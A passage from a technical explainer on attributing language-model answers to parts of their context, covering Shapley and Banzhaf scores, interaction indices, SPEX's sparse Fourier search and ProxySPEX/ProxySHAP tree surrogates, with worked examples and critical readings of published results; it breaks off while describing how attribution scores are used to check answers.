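The paper also claims that adding a redundant part to the context leaves the scores of the original parts unchanged. That can't be true if the new part copies an original part that had a positive score, because the original's score then drops to zero.

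Mutual information also describes a relationship across many cases, because a single fixed text involves no uncertainty. Estimating it takes a collection of prompts and a statistical method, so the estimate describes any one response less directly than a score computed by deleting parts of that response's context.

The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on questions from SQuAD. Sengupta and colleagues added duplicates, paraphrases and overlapping passages, and compared scores only when the model's output stayed the same. One set of 30 tests, with an overlap setting of 0.7, gave these means and standard deviations:

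| Method | Gap between removing top- and bottom-ranked parts (higher is better) | Splitting of credit among overlapping passages (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | −3.15 ± 6.77 | 0.845 ± 0.091 |
| Leave-one-out | 3.79 ± 5.48 | 0.014 ± 0.075 |
| RISE | 3.79 ± 5.48 | 0.014 ± 0.075 |

The results for RISE and leave-one-out match to every digit, so these tests give no reason to prefer RISE. Both methods also give overlapping passages almost no credit, so one would expect little splitting. In another test, on duplicated instructions, attention split credit less than RISE did (0.29 against 0.50), but RISE's score on the same measure is between 0.06 and 0.10 in an appendix. None of the comparisons includes a surrogate fitted to random masks, so they don't show whether RISE handles overlap better than ContextCite.

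*MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit among redundant sources. It breaks an answer into key points and has a language model rate how well each source supports each point. For each point, the value of a set of sources is the rating of its best member, and Shapley values divide that value among the sources. Two identical sources get half each, while sources rated 1 and 0.6 get 0.7 and 0.3. This suits payments to publishers, but the ratings measure how well a source supports the answer, not whether the model used it.

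No matter how a rule divides credit between two redundant sources, one score per source can't represent both that either source is enough and that losing both removes the effect. For a pair with a total effect of 1, the exact response score is v₁ + v₂ − v₁v₂ if the sources are redundant and v₁v₂ if they are jointly necessary, so a surrogate needs a term for the product v₁v₂ to distinguish the two cases.

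## Adding interactions: the sparse Fourier search

The missing products can go straight into the regression, with one more weight for every pair of sources:

ĝ(v) = b + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ

With enough ablations, the fitted w₁₂ would be −1 for the redundant pair and +1 for the jointly necessary pair. Including a weight for every pair adds only 15 weights for six sentences, but 4,950 for 100 sources. Including every set of up to five sources brings the total for 100 sources to about 79 million, because the number of sets of k sources among d sources grows roughly as dᵏ.

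This growth is a bigger problem for the regression than for the number of ablations. The number of ablations LASSO needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate terms, and the logarithm of 79 million is about four times that of 100. But an ordinary LASSO needs a column for each candidate, and 79 million columns are far too many. The difficulty is finding the few terms that matter without listing all the others.

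### Best fits of limited order

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) defines interaction scores as the coefficients of a regression like this one. The regression has a coefficient for every set of up to ℓ sources, where ℓ is a chosen maximum order, and minimizes squared error over all 2^d masks. The coefficients are Faith-Banzhaf scores if all masks count equally, and Faith-Shapley scores if the Shapley kernel weights the masks. When ℓ = 1, these are the ordinary Banzhaf and Shapley values.

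For the earlier example g = 2v₁ + 6v₁v₂v₃, stopping at pairs gives these weights:

| Term | Faith-Banzhaf | Faith-Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.75 | 0 |
| Source 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sources 2 and 3, each | −1.5 | −1 |
| Each of the three pairs | 3 | 3 |

Two sources interact here only when the third is present, but the surrogate has no term for all three, so the fit spreads their joint effect over the pairs. R² rises from 0.65 for the Banzhaf surrogate to 0.91 for the Faith-Banzhaf one. Adding source 2 or 3 never lowers the score, but both get negative weights, which offset the pair terms when only two sources are present. The single-source weights therefore mean little without the pair weights.

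Other definitions of interaction scores exist because the conditions that uniquely determine the Shapley value for individual sources don't determine a unique score for sets. The Shapley-Taylor index, for example, scores every set smaller than the maximum size considered only by its effect in an empty context. Tsai and colleagues show how this can fail with 11 people working on a task that needs at least two of them. Once at least two take part, each person adds 1 to the payoff and each pair subtracts 0.2 through poor cooperation. Shapley-Taylor gives zero to every person and every pair, while Faith-Shapley gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191.

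All these scores require listing every set of sources up to the chosen order. In tests by Kang and colleagues, fourth-order fits were feasible for up to 15 sources, third-order fits for up to 31, and second-order fits for up to 63.

### The Fourier expansion

SPEX avoids the list by writing the response score in a different form. For a set of sources T, let |T ∩ v| be the number of its members that mask v keeps. Then

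g(v) = Σ_T (−1)^|T∩v| × F(T)

where T runs over all subsets of the sources, including the empty set. Each term is +F(T) if the mask keeps an even number of T's members and −F(T) if it keeps an odd number. The numbers F(T) are Fourier coefficients, and each is a signed average of the response scores:

F(T) = (1/2^d) × Σ_v (−1)^|T∩v| × g(v)

With two sources there are four coefficients. The table gives them for a pair whose effects add up, a jointly necessary pair and a redundant pair:

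| | Effects add up | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with neither, one, both | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| F(∅) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| F({1}) and F({2}), each | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| F({1, 2}) | 0 | +1/4 | −1/4 |

In the "both needed" column, only the full mask has a non-zero score. That score enters F({1}) with a minus sign because the mask keeps one member of {1}, and it enters F({1, 2}) with a plus sign because the mask keeps two members of {1, 2}. The single-source coefficients are the same in all three columns, but the sign of the pair coefficient distinguishes redundancy from joint necessity.

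Over all masks, the plus and minus signs for any two different sets are uncorrelated. The variance of the response score is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding F(∅). For either of the last two pairs, the variance is 3/16. The single sources account for 2/16, so the linear fit has an R² of 0.67. Because the signs are uncorrelated, dropping some terms never changes the best values of the rest. With products instead of signs, removing one term shifts the weights of others, because the terms are correlated. Over coin-flip masks, for example, v₁ and v₁v₂ have a correlation of 0.58.

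The eight library scores from the fit by hand have Fourier coefficients of −2.06 for the empty set, F(∅), −1.36 for sentence 3, −1.25 for sentence 4 and 0.78 for the two sentences together. The other four coefficients are smaller than 0.03 in magnitude. Using only the four large coefficients predicts the scores with a typical error of 0.03 logits, compared with 0.78 for the best linear surrogate.

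### From coefficients to familiar scores

In F({i}), masks without source i count positively and masks with it count negatively. Each group contains half of the masks, so F({i}) is half of the mean score without i minus the mean score with it. That is −1/2 times the Banzhaf value, so

Banzhaf(i) = −2F({i})

The Banzhaf interaction index extends this to sets of sources. For a pair i and j, it averages g(both) − g(i only) − g(j only) + g(neither) over all subsets of the other sources. For a larger set T, it uses the same kind of alternating sum over all subsets of T.

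Every mask appears exactly once in these sums. Its sign is positive if an even number of T's members are missing, which is (−1)^|T| times its sign in F(T). The average also divides by 2^(d−|T|), the number of choices of the other sources, instead of by 2^d, so the result is larger by a factor of 2^|T|. Hence

Banzhaf interaction of T = (−2)^|T| × F(T)

For a pair, this means multiplying by 4, which gives +1 for the jointly necessary pair, −1 for the redundant pair, and 3.12 logits for sentences 3 and 4.

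Other scores combine several coefficients:

| Score for source i | Formula | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value | −2F({i}) | 2.725 |
| Shapley value | −2 × the sum of F(T)/\|T\| over odd-sized sets containing i | 2.737 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 × the sum of (−1)^\|T\| × F(T) over all sets containing i | 4.33 |

For the last row, the four large coefficients alone predict 4.29, much closer to the true value than the linear surrogate's 2.7.

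### Sorting coefficients into bins

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) assumes that only a few Fourier coefficients are far from zero (sparsity) and that these belong to small sets of inputs (low order). Two recent papers support similar assumptions. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions under which a few low-order interactions dominate a network's output. One condition is that the average output falls steadily as more of the input is removed. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that most interactions were close to zero in a check of 20 inputs per model and dataset. But both papers define an interaction as a set of inputs that has an effect only when all of them are present, or when at least one is, and a function with few such terms can have many nonzero Fourier coefficients.

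Suppose that only sentences 3 and 4 of the library text affect the answer, with rounded scores of −3.9 for neither, −2.7 for sentence 3 alone, −2.9 for sentence 4 alone and 1.3 for both. We don't know this in advance, and there are 64 possible coefficients. Give each sentence a random two-digit label:

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11 | 01 | 01 | 10 | 10 | 11 |

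Then build one mask for each two-digit code. The mask keeps a sentence if the code and the sentence's label both have a 1 in an odd number of positions:

| Code | Sentences kept | Response score |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | none | −3.9 |
| 10 | 1, 4, 5, 6 | −2.9 |
| 01 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | −2.7 |
| 11 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.3 |

A small Fourier transform of these four scores gives four signed averages, one for each bin:

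- bin 00: (−3.9 − 2.9 − 2.7 + 1.3)/4 = −2.05
- bin 10: (−3.9 + 2.9 − 2.7 − 1.3)/4 = −1.25
- bin 01: (−3.9 − 2.9 + 2.7 − 1.3)/4 = −1.35
- bin 11: (−3.9 + 2.9 + 2.7 + 1.3)/4 = 0.75

Each bin's value is the sum of the coefficients of 16 sets. A set's bin label has a 1 in each position where an odd number of its members' labels have a 1, and a 0 elsewhere. Sentences 3 and 4 have labels 01 and 10, so the pair falls into bin 11. The four non-zero coefficients happen to fall into different bins, so four runs are enough to measure them all exactly. We still don't know which set each value belongs to. Bin 11, for example, also contains {1}, {6} and {2, 5}.

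### Identifying the set in a bin

We can find out whether sentence 4 belongs to the set in a bin by running the four masks again with sentence 4 flipped, adding it to the masks that left it out and removing it from the others. This reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains sentence 4. Bins 10 and 11 change from −1.25 and 0.75 to 1.25 and −0.75, while the other two bins stay the same. Doing this for each of the six sentences takes 24 more runs, or 28 in total, and identifies all four sets.

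SPEX flips sources in groups, because flipping 100 sources one at a time would take 100 flips. A bin changes sign if the flipped group contains an odd number of the set's members. Seven well-chosen groups would be enough to identify a set with one member, since seven binary digits can give each of 100 sources a different number. Sets of up to five members need about 40 groups.

Kang and colleagues take these groups from a BCH code, an error-correcting code that adds check digits to a message so that a receiver can correct up to t wrong digits. Here the message has one digit per source, which is 1 if the source is in the set and 0 otherwise, and the check digits record which flips should reverse the bin's sign. The model runs give only the check digits, so SPEX fills in zeros for the message and runs the decoder.

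Each member of the set then counts as one wrong digit, because the true message has a 1 where SPEX wrote a 0. Each sign that other coefficients have reversed counts as another. Decoding succeeds if

(number of members) + (number of misread signs) ≤ t

Kang and colleagues set t to 5, so the decoder can correct three misread signs for a pair but none for a set of five. When a bin's value is close to zero after a flip, its sign is unreliable, so the decoder also tries the opposite sign for the least certain digits. SPEX then checks that the decoded set belongs to the bin.

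Two large coefficients can land in the same bin, in which case the signs may match neither set. SPEX therefore repeats the procedure with three independent labellings. Suppose one of them gives sentences 3 and 4 the same label. Their single-source coefficients then share a bin with a total of −2.60. If SPEX has already decoded the −1.35 for sentence 3 from another labelling, subtracting it leaves −1.25, which belongs to sentence 4 alone. In this message-passing step, SPEX subtracts each decoded coefficient from its bins in all three labellings, which can make other bins decodable. It repeats the process until it finds no new coefficients.

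The main experiments use eight-digit labels, which give 256 bins per labelling. A context of 100 sources needs 256 masks, each in 41 versions (40 flipped and one unflipped), for each of three labellings. That comes to 31,488 model runs, somewhat more than the round figure in the earlier budget table. SPEX fixes all the masks in advance, so the runs can happen in parallel.

### How well it predicts

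Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews (Sentiment) and on 100 questions each from DROP and HotpotQA. The sources were words in Sentiment and DROP and sentences in HotpotQA. DistilBERT, a small classifier, judged the reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the questions. All methods had the same number of training masks. These are average R² values on random test masks for selected length groups:

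| Dataset and number of sources | LIME | Banzhaf | Faith-Banzhaf (highest feasible order) | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.00 (fourth) | 1.00 |
| Sentiment, 32–63 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.90 (second) | 0.93 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.53 (second) | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 | 0.46 | 0.48 | – | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.84 (fourth) | 0.87 |
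| HotpotQA, 16–31 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.72 (third) | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.59 (second) | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.53 | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

SPEX beats the linear fits in every group, so interactions matter in these tasks. The gain is largest on the shortest HotpotQA contexts, but it has little practical value there, because a context of 11 sentences has only 2,048 masks, few enough to run them all. On the longest HotpotQA contexts, the gain is 0.10.

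Where an exhaustive fit is feasible, it does about as well as SPEX and sometimes better. For contexts of 16 to 31 sentences, the third-order fit reaches 0.72 and SPEX 0.67, so SPEX presumably missed some interactions among three or fewer sources. SPEX's main advantage is that it still works with 1,000 sources. Faith-Shapley did badly on the shortest HotpotQA contexts, with an average R² of −19.14 at second order and 0.73 at fourth. The likely cause is the forced match to the empty and full contexts, which also caused the negative R² of Shapley values.

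### Removal and annotated sentences

On the removal measure described earlier, SPEX performed about as well as second-order methods on Sentiment and better than every other method on DROP and HotpotQA for inputs of 32 to 63 sources. On longer inputs, it beat the linear methods.

These changes vary widely in size. On Kang and colleagues' conference poster, removing three to seven words from a film review changes the score by roughly 80% to 220% of its full value, while removing the same number of sentences from a HotpotQA context changes it by less than 1%. SPEX's lead on HotpotQA therefore comes from very small changes in the score, and doesn't show that the sentences it chose were decisive.

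HotpotQA also marks the sentences that people consider necessary for each answer. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions from each method and measured what share of their members were marked sentences. SPEX beat third-order Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shapley by 8.8 percentage points with 1,344 runs, 9.2 with 5,376 and 6.2 with 21,504, though the highest rates on the poster's plot are only around 30%. SPEX measures which sentences the model depended on, and these can differ from the ones people marked, so an unmarked sentence isn't necessarily a mistake.

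In one example, the question is which day of the week a magazine that nominated the actor George Rainsford for an award in 2017 comes out. Answering it requires three sentences: one about the nomination, one that identifies *TV Choice* as a weekly magazine, and one that says it goes on sale on Tuesdays. SPEX ranked these three as the strongest third-order interaction in a context of 128 sentences. No other third-order method in the comparison could handle a context that long.

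### A puzzle that GPT-4o mini gets wrong

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study an error by GPT-4o mini, a closed OpenAI model. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, which leaves no reason to pull the lever. The model answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true or false. The response score was the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", so a one-word answer was enough.

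Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Since these words are typical of the original puzzle, Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to it.

*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up test. Replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero. This is better evidence than a high R², because the researchers changed the prompt in a new way and the answer changed as the interaction suggested. It doesn't fully establish a four-way interaction, though, because they report no test that replaced only "pulling" and "lever", and those two replacements might have been enough.

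Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did about as badly on the same puzzle, answering correctly 11.8% of the time, but SPEX identified different words as influential. Many words in the last sentence, which says that pulling the lever may cause strain, had negative effects. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though it gives an extra reason not to pull the lever.

### Too many runs, or too many coefficients

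For the earlier 100-sentence context, SPEX would need 31,488 ablations to explain one response. The model would read about 47 million tokens, nearly a thousand times as many as for a linear surrogate fitted to 32 ablations. Shorter, four-digit labels reduce this to 1,968 runs, and Kang and colleagues say that SPEX often beats linear surrogates even then. Butler and colleagues, a team that includes most of the same researchers, found it less reliable with few runs. When they used between about 1,300 and 5,300 runs per 100 sources, SPEX became competitive with LASSO only towards the top of the range, and in the removal test it beat LASSO only on Sentiment.

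For a few dozen sources, listing the candidate sets is simpler than searching for them. Kang and colleagues suggest running LASSO directly on the Fourier terms, which they found usually predicts better than Faith-Banzhaf or Faith-Shapley. A context of 60 sentences has 1,770 pairs, which a regression can easily handle. For longer contexts, later methods such as ProxySPEX use fewer model runs by fitting decision trees first.

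More runs may not help if the spectrum isn't sparse. Suppose that eight sentences add 5 logits, but only when all eight are present. This effect is a single term when written as a product, but its Fourier form spreads equally over all 256 subsets of the sentences, with coefficients of about 0.02 logits each. Small effects of other sentences can easily hide coefficients of that size, and 37 of the subsets exceed the decoder's limit of five members. A surrogate that recovered every coefficient up to pairs would predict 0.72 logits for the full context instead of 5. Eight redundant sentences cause the same problem. Held-out coin-flip masks can miss this failure, as they can with linear surrogates, so it is still necessary to test a few single removals from the full context.

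## Reading interactions from boosted trees

SPEX identifies each large Fourier coefficient separately, even though large coefficients for sentence 3 and sentence 4 might be a clue that the two interact. ProxySPEX uses this clue. Butler and colleagues observed that when a set of sources has a large coefficient, its subsets usually have large ones too. Decision trees are good at finding effects with this structure, so ProxySPEX fits trees to ordinary random ablations and reads the interactions off them. (The "proxy" in the name is the set of trees, not a smaller language model.)

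### How often strong interactions have strong subsets

Butler and colleagues measure this pattern with the direct subset rate. Take the k largest coefficients and list their sets. For each set T on the list, remove one member at a time and find what share of the resulting smaller sets is also on the list. The rate is the average of these shares:

DSR = (1/k) × Σ_T (share of the sets T∖{i} that are on the list)

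Suppose the four largest coefficients belong to ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The empty set counts as 1 by convention. The sets {1} and {2} also count as 1, because removing their only member leaves the empty set, which is on the list. The set {1, 3} counts as 1/2, because removing source 3 leaves {1}, which is on the list, but removing source 1 leaves {3}, which is not. The rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 7/8.

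Butler and colleagues computed the rate for 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, after running SPEX on each until its R² exceeded 0.9. The rate was above 80% for every list length they tried. They could nearly always build up a set on the list by adding one source at a time, with every intermediate set also on the list. A stricter requirement, that every subset be on the list, held less often as the list grew.

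These rates are weaker evidence than they seem. A list of only the empty set and single sources has a rate of 100% even though it contains no interactions, and the published average includes such terms. The models were also a small text classifier and CLIP, which matches images to captions, so neither generated an answer from a context.

A better reason to expect the pattern in context attribution is that the Fourier form spreads the effect of a group of jointly necessary or redundant sources equally over all the group's subsets. Both kinds of group therefore have a direct subset rate of 100%, even if no member of a jointly necessary group has any effect by itself.

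### From masks to a list of coefficients

A decision tree predicts the response score by applying a series of tests to the mask. It might first check whether the mask keeps sentence 3 and, if so, whether it also keeps sentence 4. Each series of results ends at a leaf, which holds a prediction. Boosting fits many small trees in turn, each to the errors that the previous trees left, and adds up their predictions.

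ProxySPEX has four steps:

1. Draw coin-flip masks and record the response score for each.
2. Fit boosted trees to these records, choosing their settings by five-fold cross-validation.
3. Work out the exact Fourier coefficients of each tree, add them up across trees, and keep the largest.
4. Optionally, refit the kept coefficients to the recorded scores by regression, if this lowers the cross-validation error.

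In step 2, Butler and colleagues tried trees of depth 3, depth 5 and unlimited depth, with 500, 1,000 or 5,000 trees and two learning rates. Comparing these 18 combinations takes no further runs of the language model. For film reviews and captioned images, about 200 coefficients were enough in step 3 to predict as well as the full set.

At each point, the algorithm greedily chooses the question that most reduces the error, without considering later splits. If sentence 3 has a strong effect of its own, the tree will probably split on it early, and later splits can then capture a larger effect of sentence 4 when sentence 3 is present. Boosted trees also did much better than random forests, which average many trees instead of fitting each one to the remaining errors. Butler and colleagues explain that forests poorly represent a sum of several separate groups of interacting sources.

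### Two small trees by hand

The rounded library scores from the previous section were −3.9 with neither sentence 3 nor sentence 4, −2.7 with sentence 3 alone, −2.9 with sentence 4 alone and 1.3 with both. A tree limited to three leaves would split on sentence 3 first, and then on sentence 4 where sentence 3 is present:

- sentence 3 removed: predict −3.4, the average of −3.9 and −2.9;
- sentence 3 kept, sentence 4 removed: predict −2.7;
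- both kept: predict 1.3.

The extraction works upwards from the leaves. A leaf has one coefficient, its prediction, which belongs to the empty set. At a split on source i, let A be the coefficient of some set on the removed side and B the coefficient of the same set on the kept side, using zero for a side where the set is missing. In the combined tree, that set has coefficient (A + B)/2, and the set with source i added has coefficient (A − B)/2.

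At the split on sentence 4, A is −2.7 and B is 1.3. The empty set gets −0.7 and {4} gets −2.0. At the split on sentence 3, the removed side has only −3.4 for the empty set. Combining the two sides gives

- F(∅) = (−3.4 − 0.7)/2 = −2.05
- F({3}) = (−3.4 + 0.7)/2 = −1.35
- F({4}) = (0 − 2.0)/2 = −1.00
- F({3, 4}) = (0 + 2.0)/2 = 1.00

This tree is still wrong when sentence 3 is missing, because it gives one prediction for two different scores. Its errors are −0.5 with neither sentence and 0.5 with sentence 4 alone. A second tree, with four leaves, can fit these errors exactly. Its coefficients are −0.25 for {4} and −0.25 for {3, 4}. Adding the two trees gives −2.05, −1.35, −1.25 and 0.75, the same four coefficients that the bins of the sparse Fourier search recovered. (Real boosting adds only a fraction of each tree's prediction, such as a tenth, which is why it needs hundreds of trees.)

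### Results on four datasets

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with LASSO and SPEX on these inputs:

| Dataset | Sources per input | Inputs | Model runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256–512 words | 20 | 4,096–36,864 |
| DROP | 256–512 words | 50 | 4,096–36,864 |
| HotpotQA | 64–128 sentences | 50 | 768–7,168 |
| MS-COCO captioned images | 60–85 words and image patches | 50 | about 710–4,360 |

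The last column follows from the budget given earlier, 2 to 8 times d log₂ d masks. Averaged over the datasets, ProxySPEX had an R² about 15% to 25% higher than LASSO's, depending on the number of runs. LASSO levelled off as the number of masks grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving, as one would expect if interactions cause most of LASSO's remaining error.

Removing the sources ProxySPEX chose also changed the model's output over 20% more than removing those LASSO chose. LASSO picks the sources with the largest weights, while ProxySPEX, like SPEX, searches for the group whose joint removal should change the prediction most.

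The boosted-tree method needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX on film reviews and captioned images. It was only about three times as fast on the reviews and five times as fast on the images, partly because fitting the trees takes time too. The speedup should be closer to tenfold with a large language model, where the ablations take nearly all the time.

HotpotQA is the closest of the four to ordinary context attribution, because its sources are sentences and the model has to combine several documents. ProxySPEX beat LASSO there on both tests. The model is listed as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the main text, but as the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, run at reduced numerical precision, in the appendix.

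In this test, unlike in a ContextCite run, Butler and colleagues replaced each missing sentence with a placeholder token and scored the response by the perplexity of the original answer, which depends on the average log-probability of its tokens. This choice of scale affects which sources interact, so it could explain some of the advantage over LASSO. For 100 sentences, even the smallest ProxySPEX run also takes about 40 times as many ablations as a 32-ablation linear fit.

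### Exact scores from the leaves

A tree of depth d can have up to 4^d non-zero Fourier coefficients, because it has up to 2^d leaves and each leaf contributes to the coefficients of the 2^d subsets of the sources on its path. That is 4,096 coefficients at depth 6 and about a million at depth 10. ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients, which saves computation but discards many small ones whose combined effect could be significant.

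Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, avoid the Fourier step. Their method, ProxySHAP, calculates each interaction score directly from the leaves. For the Banzhaf interaction of a set T, one leaf contributes

(−1)^u × c / 2^(m − |T|)

where c is the leaf's prediction, m is the number of sources on the path to it, and u is the number of T's members that the path removes. If T contains a source that isn't on the path, the leaf contributes nothing. The Shapley interaction index, which extends Shapley values to sets of sources, uses the same sign and a different divisor:

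(−1)^u × c / ( (m − |T| + 1) × C(m − |T|, a) )

where a is the number of sources on the path, other than T's members, that the path keeps.

In the first small tree, the leaf that removes sentence 3 contributes nothing to the interaction between sentences 3 and 4, because its path doesn't include sentence 4. The leaf that keeps only sentence 3 contributes 2.7 and the leaf that keeps both contributes 1.3, for a total of 4.0. The second tree contributes −1.0. The Banzhaf interaction is therefore 3.0 logits, which matches four times the Fourier coefficient of 0.75.

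Computing each interaction takes one pass over the leaves, so the time depends on the size of the tree, not on the number of subsets its paths contain. At depth 10, a path includes 45 pairs but 1,024 subsets. In tests on nine datasets, Thies and colleagues found this method between 2 and more than 10,000 times faster than extraction through Fourier coefficients. The main exception was third-order interactions in trees of depth 3, where the Fourier method could be slightly faster. The speedup does not reduce the number of model runs, so with a slow language model the main practical benefit is being able to use deeper trees and keep their small terms.

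### Correcting the trees' own error

Scores that are exact for the trees are only estimates for the language model. ProxySHAP can correct them as Witter and colleagues correct single-source values, by using the ablations already run to estimate the interactions in the trees' error, g − ĝ, and adding these to the trees' scores. With coin-flip masks and Banzhaf interactions, the estimate for a pair of sources is four times the average error, after flipping the error's sign for every mask that keeps exactly one of the two.

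The correction removes bias but adds noise. If the trees' errors are typically 0.5 logits and there are 1,000 masks, each pair's correction has a standard error of about 4 × 0.5/√1,000 = 0.06 logits. A context of 100 sources has 4,950 pairs, and the largest false correction among them would be about 0.25 logits. The correction also lengthens the list of interactions from a few pairs to all of them, because it gives nonzero scores even to pairs that never appear together on a path, which the trees alone score as exactly zero.

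Thies and colleagues prove that for Shapley interactions of up to k sources, the variance bound grows in proportion to d^(k−1) divided by the number of masks. The bound assumes that masks are equally likely to keep any number of sources, which isn't true of coin-flip masks. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 sources, or when the number of masks is much larger than d^(k−1). In their tests, it improved pair scores in inputs of up to 90 features if there were enough masks, but made third-order scores worse above about 30 features. Reusing the training masks for the correction worked better than setting some aside for it.

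### What the ProxySHAP benchmarks cover

Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets, explaining 30 examples from each in most experiments. ProxySHAP's estimates were usually closer to the exact interaction scores than those of ProxySPEX and the other estimators, often with squared error several orders of magnitude lower. A regression with a term for every interaction was sometimes more accurate than the trees, particularly for pairwise interactions, but it became impractical with many features.

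These results provide little evidence about long contexts, because the only text dataset consisted of film reviews divided into 14 parts and classified by DistilBERT. In 24 of the 54 datasets, the model being explained was itself made of boosted trees, which may favour a tree surrogate. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other kinds of model. They also gave ProxySPEX untuned trees so that both methods would start from the same fit, although the original ProxySPEX procedure includes cross-validated tuning.

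A separate test with CLIP used inputs closer in size to a real context, with 60 to 72 words and image patches each. On 200 image–caption pairs, ProxySHAP without the correction ranked important inputs better than ProxySPEX or the regression designed for this task. The correction made the calculation about ten times slower and didn't improve the result.

### When trees fit badly

Greedy trees have trouble finding an interaction when its smaller subsets have only weak effects on their own. Suppose the score is 1 if a mask keeps both of two sources or neither, and 0 if it keeps exactly one. Splitting on either source leaves an average of 0.5 on both sides, so the first split doesn't reduce the error, even though splitting on both sources would predict the score perfectly. A double negative comes close to this pattern, because removing one of the negatives reverses the meaning and removing both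 restores it.

Butler and colleagues confirmed the weakness with an artificial function made of ten random five-source interactions and none of their subsets. Boosted trees predicted it poorly, though they did well on a similar function that included all the subsets. Exact cancellation is probably uncommon in factual contexts, where removing evidence usually lowers the score on average.

Large groups, such as the eight jointly necessary sentences that SPEX fails on, are also hard for trees. Only one coin-flip mask in 256 keeps all eight sentences, so the trees have few examples to learn from. Trees of depth 3 or 5 can't represent the full interaction, because no path includes eight sources.

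### Why the output is hard to read

A list of 200 signed coefficients isn't an explanation that most people can use, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to interpret than single-source scores. Converting the coefficients to products helps. The four library coefficients become

ĝ = −3.9 + 1.2v₃ + 1.0v₄ + 3.0v₃v₄

which shows directly that each sentence adds about 1 logit alone and that the pair adds another 3.

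The product form can also mislead when more than two sources interact. A pair's coefficient describes how the two sources interact when all others are absent, and terms for larger groups may change or reverse that effect in the full context. When Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to find training images that worked together, one pair it identified as cooperating consisted of redundant pictures of birds. They attribute this to strong interactions between those pictures and others.

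For a single response, it is more practical to report the few strongest groups and then check each one by removing its members separately and together from the full context. Butler and colleagues note that the open-source package SHAP-IQ includes both SPEX and ProxySPEX. Its version of ProxySPEX shortens the list automatically by keeping just enough coefficients to account for 95% of the total squared size of all coefficients.

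### Choosing between a linear and a tree surrogate

ProxySPEX and ContextCite both use coin-flip masks, so the same ablations can train both surrogates. The choice between them can therefore depend on how well each predicts the response being explained:

1. Hold out some masks for testing, as before, and fit LASSO and boosted trees to the rest.
2. For each test mask, subtract the trees' squared error from LASSO's squared error.
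3. Use the trees if the average difference is more than twice its standard error and the improvement is large enough to matter. Otherwise, use the linear surrogate, which is easier to read.

Here are some invented test errors, in logits, for the library answer in a context of 100 sentences:

| Training masks | Linear surrogate | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 256 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
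| 512 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| 1,024 | 0.78 | 0.35 |

With 128 masks, the linear surrogate is better. With 256, the trees' squared error is lower by only 0.08 on average. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.4 across masks, the standard error of the average over 32 test masks is 0.07, so the advantage could easily be chance. With 512 masks, the average difference is 0.34, which would be nearly four standard errors even if the standard deviation were 0.5.

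The linear surrogate's R² shows how much boosted trees could improve the fit. If it is 0.95 on a large enough test set, trees can add at most 0.05, which doesn't justify running another thousand ablations. If it has levelled off at 0.5, interactions are likely to account for much of the remaining variance, and more masks could be worthwhile.

Tree settings matter most when few masks are available. Thies and colleagues found that shallow trees did better with small budgets and deeper trees with large ones. For inputs with many features, 2,000 trees of depth 3 with a learning rate of 0.05 did better at small budgets than the default of 100 trees of depth 6 with a learning rate of 0.3. Testing only the default could therefore overstate how well a linear surrogate does relative to boosted trees.

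The final test should use only the coefficients that will appear in the report, because dropping small terms can raise the error. If the full set of trees has an error of 0.52 logits but the ten strongest terms have an error of 0.80, those ten terms predict no better than the linear surrogate. A separate test should check a few single-source removals from the full context, as with a linear surrogate.

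## Using the scores: checking answers, pruning contexts and tracing injected text

A surrogate can miss a redundant source, rank sources in the wrong order, or get the size of an effect wrong. How much each error matters depends on what someone does with the scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried ContextCite on three tasks: checking a model's answers, shortening the context to improve its answers, and finding text planted to change the answer.

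### Checking an answer against its own sources

If the sources behind an answer don't support it, the answer may well be wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a test for Llama-3-8B, using 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions:

1. The model reads the whole context and answers in a word or short phrase.
2. ContextCite scores the context's sentences, using 256 ablations.
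3. The model merges the question and its answer into one self-contained statement.
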